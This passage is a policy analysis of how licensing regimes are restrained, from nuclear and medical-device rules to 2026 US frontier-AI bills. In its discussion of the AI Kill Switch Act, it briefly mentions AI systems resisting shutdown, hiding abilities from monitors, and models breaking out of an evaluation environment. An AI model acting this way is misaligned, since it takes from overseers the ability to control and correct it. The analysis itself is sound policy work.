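For example, suppose a new valve would cost $30 million and reduce the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by 1 in 100,000. If the reactor will run for 20 more years, the valve prevents an expected loss of $20 million, ignoring interest. That is less than its cost, so it fails the test. At a reactor with 40 years left, it prevents an expected loss of $40 million and passes. An old plant may therefore avoid a change that would be justified at a new one.

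In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down the rule because it appeared to let the commission consider cost even when setting the minimum level of safety. The commission reissued the rule with exceptions in 1988, and the court upheld it the next year. Under those exceptions, officials can skip the cost test if a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public or brings a plant into compliance with existing requirements. Neither Congress nor the commission has ever defined "adequate protection" numerically.

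The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan tested the rule. In March 2012 the commission ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power and to improve the vents on certain reactors, and it justified both orders as necessary for adequate protection. A third order required better instruments in the pools that hold used fuel. The commission could not justify that order in the same way, so it exempted it from the rule. Staff also proposed adding filters to the vents to trap radioactive material, but the commission did not order them, and in 2015 it dropped the idea because the expected benefit was too small.

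The cost test is close to a principled limit because it ties each new duty to the danger that duty would remove. But it is weakened because the officials it restrains also decide when the exceptions apply. It also doesn't shrink a regime, since it leaves old requirements in place, and it gives little help to a company that has not yet received a license.

More recent reforms have focused on those applicants. Demand for electricity was rising, partly because of data centers, and both parties wanted more reactors. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 told the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes after construction begins. He gave it until November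 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. Reactors still need a license, but these reforms aim to make it faster and cheaper to get.

### Exemptions and a court ruling for medical devices

In the early 1970s the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive implant, injured thousands of American women. Its maker had not needed government permission to sell it. In 1976 Congress divided medical devices into three risk classes. Class I devices, including bandages, must meet only basic requirements such as honest labeling and good manufacturing. Class II devices must also meet standards for their type. Class III devices, such as heart valves, generally need full FDA approval.

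Congress also required companies to notify the FDA before selling most new devices, including many simple ones. A company couldn't sell its device until the FDA found it similar enough to one already on the market, so for many products the notification worked as a license.

By the 1990s companies were complaining about delays, and the FDA was spending scarce staff time on products that posed little danger. In 1997 Congress exempted most Class I devices from notification and let the agency exempt Class II devices too. Class I devices still need notification if they are substantially important in preventing harm to health or present a potentially unreasonable risk of injury. According to the FDA's usual figures, about 47 percent of device types are in Class I, and 95 percent of those are now exempt. In 2017, after Congress passed another act, the agency exempted about 1,000 types of Class II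 device.

Risk classes restrain a licensing regime well when officials can move products to higher or lower classes. The FDA moved surgical mesh for one kind of pelvic repair from Class II to Class III in 2016, after many reports of injuries, and ordered the remaining products off the market in 2019. The criterion for exempting a device is principled because it depends on the harm the device could do. After Congress expanded drug law in 1938 and 1962, that law had no comparable way to exempt whole classes of low-risk products.

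The FDA's attempt to cover more medical tests ended differently. Hospitals and laboratories design many of their own tests, such as tests for genetic diseases. The agency had long claimed that these tests were devices but generally chose not to regulate them that way. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase in regulation over four years, because it thought the tests had become more complex and more important to patients' treatment. It estimated that the rule would affect about 80,000 existing tests at nearly 1,200 laboratories, and the yearly cost would have exceeded $1 billion.

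Two laboratory associations sued, and on March 31, 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule before its first stage took effect. He held that a test designed and performed by a laboratory is a professional service, not a "device". The Supreme Court had made such rulings easier in 2024, when it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA restored the old wording of its regulation.

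The judge enforced a limit set by the wording of the statute. The FDA could reasonably argue that the danger was the same whether a laboratory designed a test or bought it from a manufacturer, since a wrong result can harm a patient just as badly in either case. The ruling stopped the agency from acting on that argument without new authority from Congress. Another law still covers the quality of the laboratories.

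Court review worked here because the FDA had published a rule and the laboratories had a year before it affected them. Courts would do little to restrain a frontier license that officials could impose at once by private letter, as the Commerce Department did with its export license on Anthropic.

### Fourteen days for embryo research

Researchers in Britain need a license to create or study a human embryo outside the body. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, no license can allow them to keep an embryo past 14 days or after the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The primitive streak is a line of cells that shows where the body will form. Anyone who breaks this rule can face up to ten years in prison.

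A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the 14-day limit on embryo research in 1984. Before the primitive streak appears, at about that point, an embryo can still split into twins and has no beginnings of a nervous system. These are reasons to stop research there, but they don't settle the matter. Someone who thinks an embryo has full moral status from fertilization would allow no research at all, and someone who cares only about the ability to feel pain would allow it for much longer. Warnock thought Parliament needed a precise line that the public could trust, even though people would disagree about where to put it.

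Britain's 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab has held since 1990, but for most of that time nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams in Britain and the United States kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, several days longer than before, and then ended the experiments because of the limit. Pressure to extend the limit soon grew. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket opposition to longer experiments in 2021, and in November 2024 Britain's regulator recommended a limit of 28 days. Supporters of the change say researchers know very little about the third and fourth weeks, when many pregnancies fail.

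Only Parliament can change the act, so the regulator cannot adopt its own recommendation. This has preserved the limit better than a rule that officials could amend would have. But the regime has widened in other ways. In 2001 Parliament let researchers use embryos to study serious diseases, and in 2008 it allowed some embryos that combine human and animal material. Researchers can also now build embryo-like structures from stem cells. The act does not cover most of these, so scientists published a voluntary code for them in 2024.

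A bright-line rule is easiest to defend while it restricts nobody. The 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold covered no model at first, so its early survival showed little about whether it would last.

### Delay in the European Union

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as systems that help choose job applicants, were to apply from August 2, 2026. The technical standards that companies needed were late, some member states had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules, and large European companies were lobbying for a pause. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the resulting law took effect in July 2026. It postponed these rules by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products by a year, from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

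Most companies will be able to check their own compliance with these rules, so the rules are not a license for them. The delay temporarily reduced what many companies had to do, but it did not change the list of high-risk uses. The same law also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse.

The new dates are drafted limits. Late standards are a good reason to wait, since a company cannot easily comply with a requirement that nobody has spelled out, but they aren't evidence that a hiring system is less risky than legislators thought. A postponement works in the opposite way to the expiry date for chemical plants, because the duties begin if European legislators do nothing. Companies that want to avoid the duties must win another vote, though their success in 2026 may encourage them to try.

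### Comparing the restraints

The table shows what happened to each regime on the four measures of widening. A dash means the restraint did not directly affect that measure.

| Regime and restraint | Threshold | People crossing a fixed threshold | Duties | Officials' discretion | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical sites: expiry | Ended in 2023 | High-risk sites had reportedly halved by 2019 | Ended, along with a planned increase | Mostly ended | Drafted |
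| Banks: higher number | Rose from $50 billion to $250 billion | Growing banks still cross it | Fell for midsize banks | Grew between $100 billion and $250 billion | Drafted |
| Reactors: cost test | – | – | Grew more slowly at existing plants | Narrowed, with broad exceptions | Partly principled |
| Medical devices: exemptions | Most of the lowest class released | – | Fell for exempt devices | Grew, in both directions | Principled |
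| Laboratory tests: court ruling | Extension blocked | – | New duties blocked | Narrowed | Drafted |
| Embryo research: bright line | Unchanged since 1990 | No embryos came close until 2016 | Permitted purposes widened | None over the 14 days | Partly principled |
| EU high-risk AI: delay | Unchanged | – | Postponed, while new bans were added | – | Drafted |

Limits written into the rules produced the most abrupt changes, but most left the danger unchanged. The chemical security program ended in a day, and the bank threshold rose fivefold. In the 1990s, the government similarly restrained its computer export controls by repeatedly raising a numerical threshold. The more principled limits worked slowly and depended on officials to apply them honestly, but they better separated dangerous activities from harmless ones.

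Limiting one part of a licensing regime often left another part free to grow. Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter bank regulation but gave the Federal Reserve more discretion. Parliament kept the 14-day limit on embryo research but widened the purposes for which the research was allowed. A frontier AI license with a fixed compute threshold but no limit on licensees' duties could expand in the same way.

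This section includes these seven regimes because something restrained them, so they cannot show how often licensing regimes expand. Nearly all of the hundreds of other regimes could have expanded. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to take a random sample from a list of licensing regimes that existed at some past date, then measure how each one's coverage and duties changed over the following decades. No published study seems to have done this across different fields.

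Some studies offer partial evidence on whether licensing regimes stop or shrink. Carollo and colleagues compiled occupational licensing laws systematically and found strong growth, but they covered only that field. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. David Lewis later found that 62 percent of the federal agencies created after 1946 no longer existed by 1997. The two results differ partly because they cover different kinds of agency. Even when an agency closes, another can take over its licenses.

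James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues came closest to studying a random sample of risk regulation in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They listed 2,878 risks, drew 100 at random, and compared how strictly Europe and the United States regulated each one from 1970 to 2004. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States. But the study measured only the difference between them, so both could have tightened or loosened their rules without changing the result.

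## Limits written into the 2026 federal AI proposals

Legislators can write restraints like these into a new statute, and several of the federal AI bills proposed in 2026 contain them. Under most of these bills, a developer could release a model without asking permission and the government could stop it, so they would not create a license in the strict sense. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the exception because it would require developers to get a federal permit to work on advanced AI.

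Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees that day and lists no later action as of September. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that the two members published in June. The law firm dates the bill itself to June, possibly because of that draft.

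Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with a Republican co-sponsor on the same day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block a model's release, but they had not published the text by mid-September. Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, and he and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in both houses that month. Anthropic's draft was still private in November.

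Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with more duties for bigger companies | $100 million of computing and $500 million in revenue | "Advanced" AI, and superintelligence | The most capable models | A very large model and a large company |
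| Who may change the trigger? | Commerce Department, upward only | Homeland Security, yearly, in either direction | The head of a new department | Not reported | Not reported |
| What may the government forbid? | Developing, releasing or using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Running a system after an incident | Superintelligence, and advanced AI without a permit | Releasing a model judged unsafe | Releasing or using a model that poses an imminent risk above a floor |
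| Who decides? | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | The new department | The government, subject to a court challenge | A federal judge |
| Does it expire? | Orders do, the act does not | No | The pause ends once the department has rules | Not reported | Not reported |
| Does it replace other powers? | Yes, federal and state | No | It adds a department | Yes, state | Yes, federal and state |

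### Triggers and the power to move them

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours. "Large" developers have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. They must also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years, must also hire a government-licensed evaluator.

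More companies would enter the higher tiers even if nobody amended the bill. If a developer's spending triples every year, its three-year total also triples every year, and that total would grow from $1 billion to $10 billion in about 25 months. A developer that reached the middle tier in January 2028 could be in the top one by February 2030 if its revenue also grew enough.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these figures but not lower them. She would have to review them at least every two years and publish her conclusion. The bill would require her to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking into account better algorithms, cheaper hardware and inflation.

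That is a principled test, but she could use it only to raise the threshold. If better algorithms let someone build a dangerous model with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the test would justify covering it, but only Congress could do so. She might also fail to raise a threshold that had become too low, for fear of being blamed for a later accident.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that sell access to large AI systems. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at current cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. As computing gets cheaper, models of a given size drop out of coverage, as they would have under California's SB 1047. But the Department of Homeland Security must redefine the covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and then every year,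 so the dollar figures in the bill might last only three months. In redefining them, the Department must consider the burden on small businesses, the abilities of the systems, and any other factor it finds relevant.

According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI kill switch bill*, the act as written would not affect open-weight models, but it might later be extended to include them in an alert system. The department must consider how developers make their weights available, so it could perhaps add some of these models by rule.

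Other bills assign this power differently. Under AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), the Secretary of Commerce could only recommend changes to Congress, just as California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would let a secretary set the thresholds, giving particular weight to what a model can do. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 fixes its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It would also make developers give their code and weights to a federal testing program, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

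Of the 2026 proposals, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act leaves the most to an official's discretion, since the head of the new department would define "advanced" AI. The definition could greatly affect how many models are covered. By Epoch AI's mid-2025 count, lowering a compute threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have raised the number from about two to 33.

### What the government could forbid

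The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its definition of catastrophe largely follows SB 53's. Both set a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage, and both exclude information available elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act's definition also covers help with a cyber weapon.

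The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass harm. Under a literal reading, a risk is imminent as soon as it exists, even if the harm is years away, though a court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning. The bill also doesn't say how probable the harm must be, so the Secretary would have to decide whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 100 people is "material".

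The licensed evaluators would instead judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. If a model had a 5 percent chance of doing $100 billion of damage and would otherwise bring $10 billion in benefits, the expected damage would be $5 billion and the expected benefit $9.5 billion. An evaluator could find that model acceptable, though many people who fear a catastrophe would not.

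The only license in the FRONTIER Act is for evaluators, since an unfavorable evaluation would not keep a model off the market. The developer would have to say how it planned to respond, and the evaluator would give an opinion on the plan. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

The AI Kill Switch Act applies only after an incident, but the incident need not involve harm. Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a system had killed at least 10 people or done $100 million in damage without anyone intending it. It could also order one if a system had resisted a shutdown, hidden an ability from its monitors, or pursued a goal that its developer and operator did not intend.

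This is a lower bar than the FRONTIER Act's, but it might not have covered the intrusion at Hugging Face. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that Lieu introduced his act days after that intrusion became known. Lieu's act excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models broke out during an internal evaluation. One of them was also unreleased, so OpenAI was not selling access to it. Officials could argue that a model is no longer being tested once it leaves its test environment, but the text does not settle this.

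The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid a kind of system regardless of what it had done. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

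Crowell & Moring list further criteria in the bill, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured computer systems without authorization. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the ban would cover existing models, given the intrusions of July. It would be much narrower if a model had to meet them all. Officials could also use the phrase "a broad range" to widen the category one case at a time, as Rizzo and Whitman describe.

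### Who decides, and how fast

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without advance notice if the danger was too imminent to allow it. The developer would have 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days after that to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds.

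A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If developers recover much of a model's cost in about 90 days, as in the earlier example, an unjustified order could take up half that period before a judge saw the case. A final order lasts another 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it indefinitely by making a new finding each time. A judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

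The Secretary would also have to follow rules that did not apply to the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Each order would have to describe the danger and state what would end the order, and Congress would have to receive a copy within three days. These rules would not necessarily have shortened the June suspension, which lasted 18 days, but they would have required officials to tell Anthropic at the start what it had to fix.

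The AI Kill Switch Act has fewer safeguards. A company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider a shutdown order, and if the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. The act sets no expiry date for shutdown orders.

The Senate draft would let companies challenge a decision in court. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), negotiators were still discussing how much power to give the government and who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. The final bill would create a license if it required models to pass a test before release.

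### Expiry, other federal powers and state law

Orders under the FRONTIER Act expire, but the act itself has no sunset clause, and neither does the AI Kill Switch Act. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI until the new department is running and has set up rules and a process for reviewing models. In March, Sanders had proposed a similar moratorium on new data centers, which would last until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. Delay would prolong the restriction under either bill, whereas the chemical security program ended because Congress did not renew it.

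The FRONTIER Act would also bar any federal official, "including the President", from using any power outside the Act to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an order that broke this rule. The clause directly addresses Dean Ball's worry that, without a narrow law, security officials would use a broader power.

The clause is weak because it depends on the official's reason for acting. In June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models. If officials gave that reason again, they could argue that the clause did not apply because they were controlling exports. A developer would then have to persuade a court that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the officials' real motive.

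The FRONTIER Act would limit states through preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. It would bar them from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The Act would also bar state rules that require approval before release, so it would apparently prevent a state from creating its own frontier license for catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors, regulate the people who use AI, and apply general laws such as those against fraud.

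The federal duties begin at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but the ban on state duties applies to developers of any AI model. If a dangerous model were trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, federal law would not require a safety report from its developer, and states could not require one. Only Congress could close this gap, since the Under Secretary could only raise the threshold. Critics worried about expansion may welcome the ban because it would stop fifty legislatures from adding their own rules. People worried about small, capable models could no longer turn to the states for protections that federal law lacks.

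### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic based its draft bill on a framework it published in June 2026. According to Baker Botts, the framework covers a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The rules would therefore cover a laboratory that had raised billions but sold little, which the state laws do not.

The draft has the same floor as the FRONTIER Act, but it names only three sources of harm: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model that escapes its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review developers regularly. CNA reports that developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other federal agency or officer could suspend one. The draft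 would also override some state laws.

Anthropic would be one of the first companies this law regulated. It had lost two products to a Commerce Department order four months earlier, so it had an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval and barring other agencies. A court hearing would also slow the government in a real emergency, although judges can issue temporary orders quickly.

Anthropic's interest does not make the clauses bad. The FRONTIER Act, which became public about three months before the press reported on Anthropic's draft, also bars other federal officials from acting. The two proposals differ most in who decides whether to stop a model. The Act's elected sponsors would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model first and justify the order later, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to convince a judge first.

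### Objections from both sides

The strongest libertarian criticism is aimed at the Sanders and Casar bill. In *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman call the bill an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech. They object to its "indeterminate" pause, prison terms and new department. They also note that a pause would shrink the AI company returns Sanders wants to use to pay for public programs, and they suspect that the real aim is control of the industry.

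They are right that the pause has no fixed end and that officials would control both its length and its scope. In reply, the Office of Sen. Sanders, one of the sponsors, cites statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would halt or delay development if their models outgrew their safeguards, and says none of them took meaningful steps to keep those promises. That supports a duty to stop when a model becomes unsafe, but it doesn't explain why a careful developer should wait for a department to write its rules.

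Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, is more hopeful. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, he expects the new Congress to want heavy-handed rules but notes that any bill must survive a presidential veto. He thinks this creates an opening for lighter legislation that deals with the main concerns. However, the veto threat ends when the president leaves office, so a law shaped by it could expand under the next president.

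Even the lighter proposals have industry critics. NetChoice, a trade group, said that the audits in the Great American AI Act could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In that draft, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed the auditors. The FRONTIER Act assigns that licensing to the new Under Secretary and lets developers impose reasonable security rules on evaluators.

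People who want stronger rules object that the government would see dangers it could not act on. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay posted online, observes that the FRONTIER Act requires developers to report a model that escapes control even if it harms nobody, yet lets the government act only on large events. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories have recently disclosed did more than $1 billion in damage or caused widespread deaths. If officials read the threshold as requiring signs of harm on that scale, they might act too late to prevent it.

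This objection is stronger against Anthropic's draft than against the FRONTIER Act. Both concern the risk of harm, so neither requires harm to have happened. But a judge who has to approve a suspension under Anthropic's draft may want firm evidence that a disaster is approaching, while a Secretary could rely on the FRONTIER Act's loose definition of "imminent". The features that would reassure supporters of stronger rules would also worry R Street and Cato.

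### Which clauses would hold

The FRONTIER Act offers the best protection against officials who want to lower a threshold, because it allows the Under Secretary only to raise it. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such protection, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act lets the official who would enforce the threshold set it. But the FRONTIER Act's limit depends on its wording. A later Congress could remove it by changing "increase" to "change", and could cite cheap, dangerous models that the original threshold had missed as the reason.

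No proposal does much to stop coverage from growing under a fixed threshold. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of the threshold every two years, but the Under Secretary can leave it unchanged if she concludes that no increase is needed. A stronger version would raise the threshold automatically unless she published evidence that the models it would exempt were dangerous. That would put the burden of proof on the government, but it would also exempt dangerous models whenever she was slow to produce the evidence.

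Duties are the easiest part of the FRONTIER Act to expand. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, review them at least once a year, and update them whenever she found it necessary or appropriate. Unlike regulators under the nuclear backfit rule, she would not have to show that a new duty's benefit justified its cost. Evaluators would also push toward expansion. An evaluator could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had already recommended an adequate fix. Recommending too many fixes would carry no similar penalty, so a cautious evaluator would recommend more.

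The clauses that come closest to principled limits on discretion tie an order to a present danger. The Secretary must lift an order once the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk, and may renew one only on current facts. The exclusion of information available elsewhere works similarly, because it removes a reason to restrict a model that adds nothing to that information. Congress could repeal these clauses too, but it would have to defend restricting models that it no longer considered dangerous, a defense it would not need if it only changed 50 people to 30.

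The exclusivity clause falls between the two kinds. It has a good rationale, since a narrow power is no limit if a broader one remains available. But a later statute could get around the clause by referring to it expressly, and Congress might pass one within weeks of a disaster. An expiry date for the whole act would be harder to evade, because supporters would need a new majority to keep the law. But supporters have a reason to refuse an expiry date, since a single senator could let the law lapse while the danger remained, as Rand Paul did with chemical security.
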